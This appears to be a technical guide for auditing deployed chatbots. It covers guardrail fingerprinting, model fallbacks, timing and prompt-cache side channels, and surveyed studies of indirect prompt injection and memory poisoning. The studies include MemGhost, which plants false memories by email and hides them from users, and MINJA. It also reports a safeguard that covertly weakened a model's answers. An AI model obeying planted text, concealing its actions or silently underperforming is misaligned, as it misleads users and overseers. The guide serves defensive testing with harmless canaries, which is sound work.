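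AP-Test classified every assistant correctly in both the input and output tests. In the input test, the assistant with the guardrail being tested for usually scored far above the others. With WildGuard's prompts, for example, the assistant that had WildGuard scored 1.00 and no other scored above 0.05. The base model made almost no difference to input test scores.

The two Aegis guardrails scored 1.00 and 0.81 with LlamaGuard's prompts. The researchers count these as correct results because Nvidia made Aegis by training LlamaGuard further, and AP-Test is meant to detect such derivatives too. A positive result therefore identifies only a family of guardrails, and an auditor would need another test to tell whether a supplier runs LlamaGuard or Aegis.

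The output test had less room for error. When tested with LlamaGuard2's prompts, an assistant running LlamaGuard3 scored 0.44, which was close to the threshold and twice its score in the input test. The result also depends on how exactly the model repeats the text. With LlamaGuard3's prompts and WildGuard on the output, the Llama assistant scored 0.12 and the GPT-4o assistant scored 0.01. A tester should read the repeated text, because a model that paraphrases a prompt may remove what the guardrail would have flagged.

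Real assistants often have guardrails on both input and output. Yang and colleagues therefore made 36 assistants based on Llama 3.1, one for each combination of six input options and six output options. The options on each side were five guardrails and no guardrail. Both tests again identified every candidate correctly.

Perfect accuracy on a set of this size leaves some uncertainty. In the main experiment, each side had 12 cases in which the assistant contained the candidate or a derivative, and 76 in which it didn't. At the 95% level, no misses in 12 cases is compatible with a miss rate of up to 22%, and no false alarms in 76 with a false alarm rate of up to 3.9%. At those upper limits, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of about 20. Even this calculation treats the cases as independent, although they reuse the same prompts and only two base models.

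### Where AP-Test can mislead

The study excluded rule-based filters, such as word lists, and outside moderation services. Yang and colleagues also consider fully proprietary guardrails a separate, harder problem. So if all four candidates test negative, the assistant probably doesn't use any of them or a closely related guardrail, but it may still have a filter from Microsoft, Amazon or Anthropic.

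General caution can produce a false positive. For example, a furniture chatbot may refuse simple general-knowledge questions because its system prompt tells it to. The chatbot would match every candidate guardrail, whichever one it had, if its off-topic filter were as strict as the one in the *AdaptPrint* trials. Yang and colleagues don't report testing assistants with such topic limits.

A control can expose this problem. The tester sends the original 50 questions, without the changes that make a guardrail flag them, and records the share $b$ that the assistant refuses. If it refuses the questions and the prepared prompts for unrelated reasons, the refusal rate due to the guardrail is roughly

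$$r' = \frac{r - b}{1 - b}$$

In an invented example, an assistant refuses 70% of the prepared prompts and 50% of the plain questions. The corrected rate is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. With $r_t = 0.9$, the match score falls from 0.60 to 0.20, and the apparent match disappears. Running the prompts for all four candidates also helps, since high scores on several unrelated guardrails suggest a cautious assistant.

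Prompts meant to identify one guardrail can also trigger others. When the researchers dropped the requirement that other systems accept LlamaGuard3's prompts, an assistant with WildGuard refused 86% of them. LlamaGuard3 itself flagged 98%, so the match score for LlamaGuard3 was 0.77 even though the assistant wasn't using it. Anyone using a prepared set should first check it against every other guardrail they can download.

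### A switch to another model

A guardrail that switches models may produce no refusal. On Anthropic's API, the response marks the point of the switch, but later replies that come straight from the substitute lack that mark, so the tester should check the model's name in every response. Only a safety classifier triggers this fallback, and the API returns an error if the first model is overloaded, so a fallback is strong evidence of a guardrail.

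In Anthropic's apps, the model label on a reply is a clue to the type of classifier that was triggered. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that biology requests currently fall back to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. If a user turns automatic switching off, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead, which is easier to record than a change of model.

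On a company's website, the tester may have to tell from the text that a substitute model has taken over. If a Claude model declines halfway through a streamed reply, the substitute continues from the partial text, so the style can change mid-answer. Without streaming, the substitute writes the whole reply. The same question can also get an answer one time and a refusal another, because the API returns the refusal if the substitute has reached its usage limit.

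According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5.5 to Sonnet 5. A tester who has identified the usual model therefore has to compare the suspect replies with those of only one or two other models. She can also pick a public event that is covered by the newer model's training data but not the older one's, and ask the chatbot about it before and after a borderline question. If the chatbot answers correctly only before, a switch is likely, provided that it doesn't search the web.

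OpenAI has used a similar arrangement in Codex, its coding assistant. Requests to GPT-5.3-Codex that looked like suspicious cyber activity went to a less capable model, which Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, identifies as GPT-5.2. When OpenAI published *Cyber Safety*, only a test version of the command-line program displayed a notice, and other versions were due to get one within days. Some checks applied to the whole account rather than to a single request, so starting a new conversation might not have restored the original model. Testing Codex also can't replace testing the API, because the two have different safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.

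### Weaker answers without a switch

A guardrail can also make a model's answers worse without switching to another model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with such a safeguard. The model still answered requests about advanced AI development, but with deliberately reduced effectiveness and no notice to the user. The system card quoted by Gizmodo lists the possible methods as changing the prompt, adding patterns to the model's internal activity, and applying small extra sets of trained weights.

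The day after the launch, following strong criticism from AI researchers, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Fortune (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason. The critics had learned of the safeguard from a paragraph in a 319-page document, not from testing.

Testers would probably have taken much longer to find the safeguard. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, so a random sample of 1,000 requests would have had a 26% chance of including at least one affected request. The bare model would also have been a poor control, because the provider had built the safeguard into its own service.

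A tester who suspects hidden weakening can compare the assistant's results on two sets of harmless tasks with known answers, one in the suspect subject and the other in a subject that no filter is likely to cover. Suppose the assistant solves 24 of 40 tasks in the first set and 36 of 40 in the second. If it were equally good at both, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur about 0.2% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The first set may be harder, so the tester should also give both sets to a model from another provider. If that model does equally well on both, difficulty is a less likely explanation, but the assistant may just be weaker in that subject.

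## What response times can add

A blocked request may take less time than an answered one, and a request that triggers a search may take more. Testers can record these times while running any of the other probes.

When an assistant streams its reply, an outsider can measure three times. The time to first token (TTFT) runs from sending the request to receiving the first piece of text. The time between tokens, or inter-token latency (ITL), is the gap between one token and the next. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, break the total time for a reply of $N$ tokens into these parts:

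$$T_{\text{total}} = \text{TTFT} + \sum_{i=2}^{N} \text{ITL}_i$$

If the first token arrives after 800 ms and 100 more follow at intervals of 20 ms, the full reply takes 2.8 seconds. The first 800 ms cover the network, any queue at the server and the time the model needs to process its input. The 20 ms gaps mostly reflect how fast the model generates tokens. On a website that shows only finished replies, the tester can measure only the total time.

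### How each part could change the timing

Retrieval can delay the first token because the search takes time and the retrieved passages give the model more input to process. The extra input may add very little delay. Sun and Xiao (2026) found in *Where the Savings Go* that skipping 1,024 tokens of input saved 68 to 69 ms on one graphics processor, so five passages of 200 tokens each would add roughly that much.

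| Part | Expected sign | Other causes of the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval before the model runs | Later first token | Busy server, hidden reasoning |
| Tool call in mid-reply | Text stops, then continues | Network fault, output filter |
| Input filter that blocks | Fixed reply that starts unusually early | Stored answer to a similar question |
| Output filter | Later first token, or text in bursts | Buffering by the website or browser |

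Any short reply finishes quickly, so a tester who suspects an input filter should compare the time to the first token, not the total response time. She should also rule out a semantic cache, which stores whole answers and reuses them for similar questions. In Yan and Zhang's tests, a stored answer arrived 70 to 450 ms sooner than a new one. She can ask about a product she has just invented, since the cache is unlikely to hold an answer to that question.

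The signs in the table are expectations based on the order in which the parts run, although Anthropic and OpenAI do document delays from switching models and from an extra safety check. *TraceLab* (2026) reports how long tool calls took in coding sessions with Claude and Codex, but the researchers already knew which tools had run, so their figures don't show how well an outsider could infer a tool from a pause. Outsiders have measured prompt caching in commercial services much more thoroughly.

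### Why a stored prompt gets a faster reply

Before a model writes anything, it computes a set of numbers, called keys and values, for each token of its input. These depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two requests begin with the same text, the server can store the numbers for that text from the first request and reuse them for the second. It can reuse them only up to the first token that differs. Most of them are therefore still usable if only the last sentence changes, but if the first word changes, the server has to compute them all again.

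Yan and Zhang model the first-token time without any stored text as $a + bL$, where $L$ is the length of the prompt, $a$ is a fixed overhead and $b$ is the cost per token. If the server has stored the first $h$ tokens, it has to process only the rest:

$$\text{TTFT} \approx a + b(L - h)$$

Prefix caching can greatly reduce the time to the first token in laboratory tests. In *KVBoost* (2026), the median first-token time for the small model Qwen2.5-3B was 440 ms in the baseline and 80 ms with prefix caching in vLLM, a widely used serving program. The test compared two complete set-ups, so caching may not explain the whole difference. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports smaller reductions on commercial APIs, of 30.9% for GPT-4o, 22.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

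Caching can distort a tester's other timings. If she sends the same probe twice, the second reply may start sooner only because the server stored the first. A break can have the opposite effect. In the *TraceLab* sessions, about 96% of input tokens came from the cache, but in one session the server had to process a large input again after the user had been inactive for ten minutes. A tester could mistake that kind of delay for a tool call.

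### Auditing a provider's cache

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They wanted to know which ones cached prompts, and whether each user, each organisation or all customers together shared a cache. A cache shared by all customers is a privacy risk, because a fast reply can show that someone else recently sent the same text. The audit worked as follows:

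1. To measure a miss, the researchers sent a new prompt of 5,000 random letters and recorded the first-token time.
2. To attempt a hit, they sent another random prompt between one and 25 times, so that the server would store it. They then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from the same account or a different one, and recorded the time.
3. They collected 250 times of each type in random order and compared the two sets.

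Limiting replies to one token made the total response time the same as the time to the first token. More than half of the APIs also reported a time measured on the server, which excludes delays from the tester's own network.

Gu and colleagues compared the sets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every waiting time, the test compares the share of each set that had arrived by then, and it takes the largest difference. They reported caching only if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million audits. Both accounts belonged to the researchers and the text was random, so they learned nothing about anyone else's prompts. Other testers should do the same and never try to guess what real customers have written.

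The audit detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. After Gu and colleagues reported this, at least five providers made changes. For Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the audit found cache sharing only within an organisation, as documented. It also revealed that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model that a retriever might use, reads each token without looking ahead, a previously unpublished design detail. Changing only the end of a text still produced a cache hit, which is possible only with this design.

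The audit did not detect DeepSeek's cache, because response times showed no significant difference even when DeepSeek's API reported that it had reused stored tokens. With other providers, the timing signal was fairly stable for prompts above about 1,000 tokens, but it weakened as prompts got shorter, until detection was no better than chance.

### CacheProbe and the gateway problem

OpenRouter is an API gateway, a service that gives customers access to many providers through one account. It normally sends customers' requests to a provider under its own credentials, so the provider sees all these customers as one organisation. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested whether this removes the separation between customers that the earlier audit had encouraged providers to introduce.

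Fahey compared three routes to the same models: directly to the provider, through OpenRouter with its default settings, and through OpenRouter with the customer's own provider key. He tested each route with one account and with two. In each of the resulting six scenarios per provider, he ran 250 pairs of requests, one meant to miss the cache and one meant to hit it, close together so that changes in load would affect both. He used prompts of 4,096 tokens and the same statistical threshold as Gu and colleagues. He also checked the field in which some APIs report how many tokens came from the cache. The tests ran in November and December 2025.

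| Provider | Direct, two accounts | OpenRouter default, two accounts | OpenRouter with own keys, two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | 100% hit rate in the API field | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Sharing detected from timing | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Hits in 4.8% of requests in the API field | No sharing detected |

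OpenAI's 4.8% is far below the 50% Fahey had set as the minimum for a positive result from the API field. But random text of this length can't match by accident, so even a few hits indicate some sharing. The study covered only one model per provider, and OpenRouter may have changed its setup since.

A tester who only compared average times would have drawn several wrong conclusions from these data. In the direct two-account test on Groq, the attempted hits averaged 140 ms faster than the misses, but the difference fell far short of the threshold and the API field showed no sign of a shared cache. On Fireworks through the gateway, the difference was only 42 ms but consistent enough to be overwhelming evidence of sharing. When Groq did reuse stored text for a single account, its replies started 306 ms later on average. OpenAI's caching did not pass the timing threshold in any scenario and showed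 up only in the API field. If an API reports cached tokens, that field is more reliable evidence of caching than response times.

### When the difference disappears

Server load can hide a cache hit. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) compared response times for cache hits and misses on models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap grew with the size of the model and the length of the stored text, shrank on a faster graphics processor, and was negligible for the smallest model. As more requests arrived per second, waiting in the queue took up most of the response time, until hits and misses were nearly indistinguishable on every model.

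Load can even reverse the result. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) measures the gap as

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}_h}{s_p}$$

where $\bar{x}_m$ and $\bar{x}_h$ are the average times for misses and hits, and $s_p$ is a measure of their spread. A value near zero means that the two sets overlap heavily. Some values were negative, meaning that hits were slower, and the researchers attribute this to unstable conditions. Load might also explain Groq's slow hits, though Fahey doesn't identify a cause.

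The same queue would affect the timing of a search or a filter, so a 70 ms delay may be easy to detect at 4 a.m. and undetectable at noon.

### A sound measurement

Suppose the tester wants to know whether the furniture shop's chatbot searches its documents only for some messages. She writes pairs of messages, one asking about the shop's policies and one that needs no documents, such as a request to turn a short sentence about a lamp into a question. She sends the two messages in each pair one after the other, in random order, each in a new conversation.

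The two prompts should be equally long, because longer prompts take more time to process. If the tester can measure only total time, the answers should be equally long too. *Time Will Tell* (2024) reports a correlation of at least 0.987 between total time and the number of tokens on local models, but only 0.370 for GPT-4o through its API. Matching the lengths therefore removes only one source of variation.

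A tester should begin each message with different text so that the server can't reuse her earlier messages. Otherwise, the first probe stores its text in the cache and later copies are fast for that reason alone, which *Isonomy* (2026) calls cache pollution. A hidden system prompt at the start of the input may still be in the cache, so she should send a warm-up message before she starts timing.

The following first-token times are invented. Eight pairs are too few for a real test, but they keep the arithmetic short.

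| Pair | Policy question (ms) | Other question (ms) | Difference (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,120 | 810 | 310 |
| 2 | 1,060 | 780 | 280 |
| 3 | 1,190 | 840 | 350 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 770 | 240 |
| 5 | 890 | 950 | −60 |
| 6 | 1,150 | 820 | 330 |
| 7 | 1,080 | 790 | 290 |
| 8 | 2,730 | 830 | 1,900 |

The mean difference is 455 ms, mostly because of one very slow reply in pair 8. The median, 300 ms, is a better summary.

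A permutation test gives the probability of getting a median at least that large by chance. If the type of question made no difference, the two times in each pair could equally well have been swapped, which would reverse the sign of their difference. Eight pairs give $2^8$, or 256, combinations of signs. Eight of these produce a median of at least 300 ms, so the probability is 8/256, or 3.1%.

With 250 pairs there are far too many combinations to list, so a computer tries a random sample of them. If $b$ of $M$ random combinations give a median at least as large as the observed one, the probability is

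$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + M}$$

With 9,999 random combinations, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 10,000. If the tester makes several timing comparisons, she should divide her significance threshold by the number of comparisons, as Gu and colleagues did.

Median response times can be misleading if a component is active about half the time. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) found that the median was unstable when about half of all requests hit the cache, because it lay on the boundary between fast and slow replies. An assistant that searches in half its sessions could cause the same problem. A tester can check for this by plotting all the times and looking for two separate clusters.

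### Why timing shouldn't decide

The invented result shows that policy questions probably take longer, but not why. Many models reason before they answer, and the product may hide that text. Answering a question about the small print may take more reasoning than rephrasing a sentence. To check this, the tester can put the relevant policy in the bare model's prompt and time the same pairs there. If the gap between the two kinds of question is just as large, the delay doesn't suggest a search.

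The comparison can also miss retrieval. If the shop's software searches its documents before answering every message, both response times in each pair include the search, and the difference is close to zero. Comparing the chatbot's times with the bare model's wouldn't solve this, because the two probably run on different servers. The best comparison uses a test copy in which the owner switches retrieval on and off.

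Routing can also produce false signals. Providers run many servers, and *Isonomy* notes that a cache hit can send a request to a different server with a different queue. A gateway may choose a different provider each time. Some services may delay replies on purpose to hide cache hits, and those delays can look like a search or a safety check.

A delay is therefore modest evidence that an assistant searches only for some questions. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of assistants that search this way show a clear delay, and 40% of other assistants do too. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise a tester's belief that the assistant searches this way from 30% to 39%.

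Timing is more useful when it agrees with an independent observation. If the chatbot pauses mid-reply and the tester's server logs a visit during the pause, a tool call explains both. If refusals always use the same words and start much sooner than ordinary replies, an input filter is more likely to have produced them than the model. Neither the pause nor the early start would justify a finding in a report on its own.

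### What it costs to hide a cache hit

The simplest defence is to give each user or organisation a separate cache, but the server then has to process the same text again for each one. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3% to 38.9% on one with 70 billion. Yan and Zhang measured an increase of 44% to 46% on a model with 14 billion parameters.

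A provider can also keep one shared cache and delay the fast replies. In Yan and Zhang's tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, delaying every reply that used sensitive text raised the median response time from about 150 ms to 417 ms. Their system, Mirage, starts delaying replies only once the same user quickly tries a second continuation of a sensitive text, so an ordinary first visitor still waits about 150 ms. With the delay active, a classifier separated cache hits from misses with an AUC of 0.53, close to chance.

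Pennas and colleagues instead let users share stored text until more than one of them has used it, and then restrict further sharing. Their system had up to 30% lower response times than separate caches. But Sun and Xiao found that the system's records of who had stored each text created a new leak, which almost always revealed whether a given text was in the cache.

Sun and Xiao also show that delaying only the reply that used the cache isn't enough. The server still finishes that request early and moves on to the next, so the requests waiting behind it finish early too. Random delays could hide this pattern, but to make it nearly useless they had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply, about 9 to 16 times the time saved. Sun and Xiao prove that if customers can detect nothing about each other's stored text, they gain no speed from it, and only the provider saves money.

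They recommend a separate cache for each group of users who trust each other. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) similarly proposes tying each stored entry to the account that created it. Neither approach separates the customers of a gateway such as OpenRouter unless the gateway includes a customer identifier with each request it sends to the provider.

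## Which injection channels each finding reveals

Once a tester knows which components an assistant has, she can work out who can write to the sources they read. A component is an injection channel only if an outsider can write to its source. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot retrieves from a returns manual that only two managers can edit and from customer reviews that anyone with an account can post. A retrieval test gives a positive result for both, but only the reviews let a stranger get text to the model.

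In the table, a "code" is a random string that the tester generates for that one probe.

| Finding | Text that enters | Who can write it | How long it lasts | What it could affect | Harmless canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieves documents | Passages from the store | Anyone who can add or edit a document | Until someone removes it and the software updates its index | Every user whose question brings up the passage | Code in a review the tester posts as a customer |
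| Reads web pages | Page text, including comments and adverts | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | As long as the page or a stored copy exists | Conversations that read the page | Code on the tester's own page |
| Reads email | Subject, body, attachments | Anyone who knows the address | Until someone deletes the message | The mailbox's owner, and whatever the assistant can do for her | Code in an email between test accounts |
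| Calls tools (results) | Field values, such as a delivery note | Whoever fills in the field | The conversation, and again whenever the tool returns the record | The current task and later tool calls | Code in a test order's delivery note |
| Calls tools (descriptions) | Each tool's name and instructions for use | The tool's developer | Until the developer changes it or the operator removes the tool | Every conversation in which the model sees the tool | Code in a description in the test copy |
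| Browser resends the history | Earlier turns | The visitor, or other software in her browser | The conversation | That conversation and its tool calls | Lamp colour changed in an earlier reply |
| Has persistent memory | Saved notes | The user, authors of content the assistant reads, and anyone who shares the store | Until someone deletes it or newer notes replace it | Later conversations | Invented fact in a test email, then a question in a new conversation |
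| Accepts links that pre-fill a prompt | A message the user didn't write | Whoever publishes the link | One conversation, or longer if the assistant saves it | Users who click the link | Link to a harmless question containing a code |

If the shop connects its chatbot to another company's delivery service, that company may write the tool description and may be able to change it after the shop has approved the tool. This channel is easy to overlook because the shop seems to control the description. To check for it in the test copy, the delivery company adds a code to the description without telling the shop's staff. If the chatbot can then repeat the code, the new description reached the model without the shop's approval.

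Re-sent chat history is a direct injection channel, since the visitor who edits it is usually the one who reads the answer. This channel matters more when the chatbot can act at the shop's expense, such as by issuing a refund.

### Who can write to the source

The owner can usually tell the tester who is supposed to edit a source, but other people may also be able to change its contents. A supplier may send product sheets that go straight into the document store, or the software may copy the shop's web pages every night, including customer reviews. Some of the shops in Kaya and colleagues' sample whose chatbots repeated customer reviews may have thought that outsiders couldn't add text to their document store.

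A source can also be partly open. In an order record, the shop's software writes the order number and price, but the customer writes the delivery note. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) placed their test text only where an attacker could plausibly put it. They used fields such as "message" and "review" in tool results, comments and configuration files in code projects, and sidebars and adverts on web pages. A tester can likewise mark the fields in each tool's output that outsiders fill in.

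A report should also define "outsider". *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) counts employees, contractors and suppliers among the possible attackers, because these people know the names and projects that make a false message convincing. The returns manual is closed to customers, but if every shop assistant can edit it, the report should name that group.

To confirm that outsiders can write to a source, the tester should plant the canary using only an outsider's access. For example, she can post a review containing the code from an ordinary customer account. If the code comes back in an answer, the text has passed every check along the way, including any moderation. Having the owner insert the review directly into the database shows only that the chatbot reads reviews. Real customers can see a public review, so she should use the test copy or agree with the owner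 on when he will delete it.

A code in the reply shows only that outside text reaches the model. To learn whether the model obeys that text, the tester can plant a harmless instruction, like the earlier request to end a summary with "marigold". *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as compromised only if planted text changes its actions or decisions. The assessment should record both whether the text arrives and whether the model obeys it, because a model that ignores the instruction still reads the text, and the operator could later replace it with one that obeys.

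### Documents, web pages and tool results

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023, in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the paper demonstrated attacks such as data theft on systems already in use.

PoisonedRAG (2024) applies specifically to retrieval. *ER-MIA* (Piehl, Xi and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that an attacker can reliably corrupt the answers to chosen questions by adding documents to the store. These documents need not contain instructions for the model. If a false page in the shop's document store says customers have only two days to return a lamp, the chatbot may repeat that limit.

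*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentPoison, an attack that succeeded more than 80% of the time even though the planted entries made up less than 0.1% of the store. AgentPoison assumes the attacker can write to the store directly, so it applies much more to the public reviews than to the managers' manual.

The marigold test can't detect this weakness because it contains an order but no false claim. A harmless alternative is to ask about an imaginary product, the Tarnholt lamp, after the owner lists its height as 41 cm on the product sheet and the tester posts a review that gives it as 58 cm. If the chatbot answers "58 cm" without mentioning a review, it is presenting a stranger's claim as the shop's own information.

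Several measurements from 2026 show how often newer models act on planted text. For the largest, Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from 2025. Each participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the model took a specific harmful action and then hid it from the user in its final reply.

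Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models as agents that run commands in a terminal, planting text in places such as files, file names and program output. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) concerns attacks that tamper with the user's task. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) measures the effect of planting text in the documents a model uses to write compliance papers. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) includes 30 cases in which coding agents read planted text in emails, files and web pages.

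| Measurement | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 8.4% (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-Nano) | 41.9% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) |
| *Beyond Instruction Override* | 11.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 23.2% (DeepSeek V3.1) |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | 10.7% (Claude Sonnet 5) | 89.7% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
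| *AutoRedClaw* | 16.7% (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5) | 23.3% (Codex with GPT-5.4) |

The second row leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.6. It scored 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating that figure as evidence of robustness. The two *AutoRedClaw* figures represent five and seven successes out of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

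The rates in different rows measure different things. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate is 1.0% in the competition, 11.1% in *Beyond Instruction Override* and 16.7% in *AutoRedClaw*. The competition divides successes by all attempts, including participants' first drafts, and usually counts an attack as a success only if it is also concealed. These rules probably explain part of the difference. A tester therefore can't treat a model's published rate as the risk for her own assistant.

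A low success rate per attempt also offers limited protection if an attacker can keep trying. At 0.5% per attempt, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.995^{200}$). In the competition, successes grew roughly in line with attempts on every model, and even Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios. But participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. A stranger who posts a review usually knows much less, although she might learn some of it with the same black-box tests.

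Attackers can also develop attacks on one model and use them on another. The researchers replayed 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 against the other models, and between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

Whether an injection attack works can depend on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in their simple test agent and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex with the same models. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) worked again. *AutoRedClaw* reports an even larger gap for attacks that go through a file of standing instructions, which an agent reads in later sessions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 86.7% of cases in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and in 13.3% in Claude Code. The two agents use different files,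 so the comparison isn't exact, but it supports testing the whole assistant instead of relying on results for its model.

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, success rates varied with the type of attack. Attempts to override Claude Sonnet 5's instructions never succeeded, and attempts to extract data succeeded in 2% of trials. The average success rate against it was 10.7%, which is higher than the rate for any of the four types reported individually, so some other type must have worked much more often. Against GPT-4o, attempts to falsify the content succeeded every time. So an assistant can resist orders from a document and still repeat its false claims, which is another reason to run the Tarnholt test.

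An attack can succeed even when the answer looks normal. GPT-5 acted on planted text in 26.3% of Nguyen and colleagues' runs, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3% of them. It often treated the planted instructions as a necessary step and carried them out along with the requested work. Testers who use a harmless instruction that involves a tool should therefore check the tool's log as well as the reply.

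### Email that becomes memory

Anyone who knows an email address can send mail to it. If the assistant that reads the mail can also save memories, a single message may influence conversations for months after the user deletes it.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested this on personal agents, which handle a user's mail and files over long periods and keep notes. In their attack, MemGhost, a trained model writes one email that plants a false memory. The attacker sends it once and never sees how the agent reacts. The researchers put each email in a test inbox among ordinary messages, then asked a related question in a new session.

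An attack counted as a success only if three things happened in the same case:

$$\text{E2E} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_{\text{inj}}^{(i)}\, I_{\text{stl}}^{(i)}\, I_{\text{eff}}^{(i)}$$

E2E stands for end to end, and $N$ is the number of cases. Each indicator $I$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise: the agent saved the false memory (inj), its visible reply didn't reveal this (stl), and the memory later changed its behaviour (eff). The indicators are multiplied, so a case counts as a success only if all three conditions hold.

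In 56 cases that the researchers had kept out of training, the results depended heavily on what the user was doing.

| Situation | OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code SDK agent with Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks the mail on a schedule, with no user present | 87.5% | 71.4% |
| User asks the agent to check the mail | 75.0% | 48.2% |
| User also asks what the agent checked and did | 1.8% | 23.2% |

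News reports usually give only the first row. With 56 cases, the 87.5% could reflect a true rate from about 76% to 94%. Despite the low figures in the last row, OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of those cases and the Claude agent in 33.9%, but the agents usually disclosed something about it when the user asked.

In a canary test, the tester should therefore email the invented fact to the agent and let the agent process it once on a schedule and once at her request. She should ask the agent to explain its actions only in a separate run with a new fact, because the question can change the agent's reply and perhaps what it saves.

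A negative result is weak evidence that this channel is closed. Zhang and colleagues also tried five kinds of hand-written attack, and none fully succeeded on either agent. Emails from an automated search, which repeatedly revised each one against a simulated agent, fully succeeded in 40% of scheduled runs on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, but never with Sonnet 4.6. An agent that ignores a tester's plain email might still accept a more carefully crafted one. An ordinary fact worth remembering, such as a test contact's new phone extension, is a fairer probe than a bare code.

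The study starts with the message already in the inbox, so it doesn't account for attacks that a spam filter would stop. It also assumes users don't routinely inspect the agent's notes. The researchers used their own isolated installations and no real person's mail.

### How to read a 98% storage rate

Torres and colleagues studied a similar attack, GhostWriter, on a simulated office assistant. They delivered false information by email and calendar invitation to five memory designs, each running on four fairly small models. On average, the assistants stored about 98% of it, and about 60% later changed what the assistants did.

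The 98% is mostly because the assistants automatically process every incoming message into memory, so an attacker hardly has to persuade them. The two designs that sometimes failed to store the planted text, Mem0 and ExpeL, rewrite a message before saving it. If a memory test shows that an assistant saves nearly everything it reads, the tester should treat anyone who can send it a message as able to write to its memory.

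The 60% needs more care because Torres and colleagues describe it as the activation rate after retrieval. If it excludes cases in which the assistant never retrieved the false memory, the rate for the whole attack is

$$P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{activated} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Retrieval averaged around 94% with the two models that retrieved best. Multiplying 0.98, 0.94 and 0.60 gives about 55%, and the result would be lower with the other two models. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* makes the same point about another study, which also measured writing and later use separately. MemGhost's figures already cover the full sequence, so comparing its 87.5% with GhostWriter's 60% would be misleading.

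Memory also makes an attack harder to trace and undo, because one successful write can influence many later decisions and its origin is difficult to establish once the original message is gone (*Taming OpenClaw*, 2026). The tester can make her probes traceable by planting a different phone extension in each channel. *Taming OpenClaw* also recommends saving checkpoints from which an operator can restore a clean memory, and the owner should make one before testing.

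### Memory that users share

An attacker may not need email if several users share one memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user who only chats with the agent. The agent stores its past questions and reasoning as examples for later tasks. The attacker's conversations add misleading examples, which the agent may follow when another user asks something similar. In the paper's medical example, a request for one patient's prescription returns another patient's.

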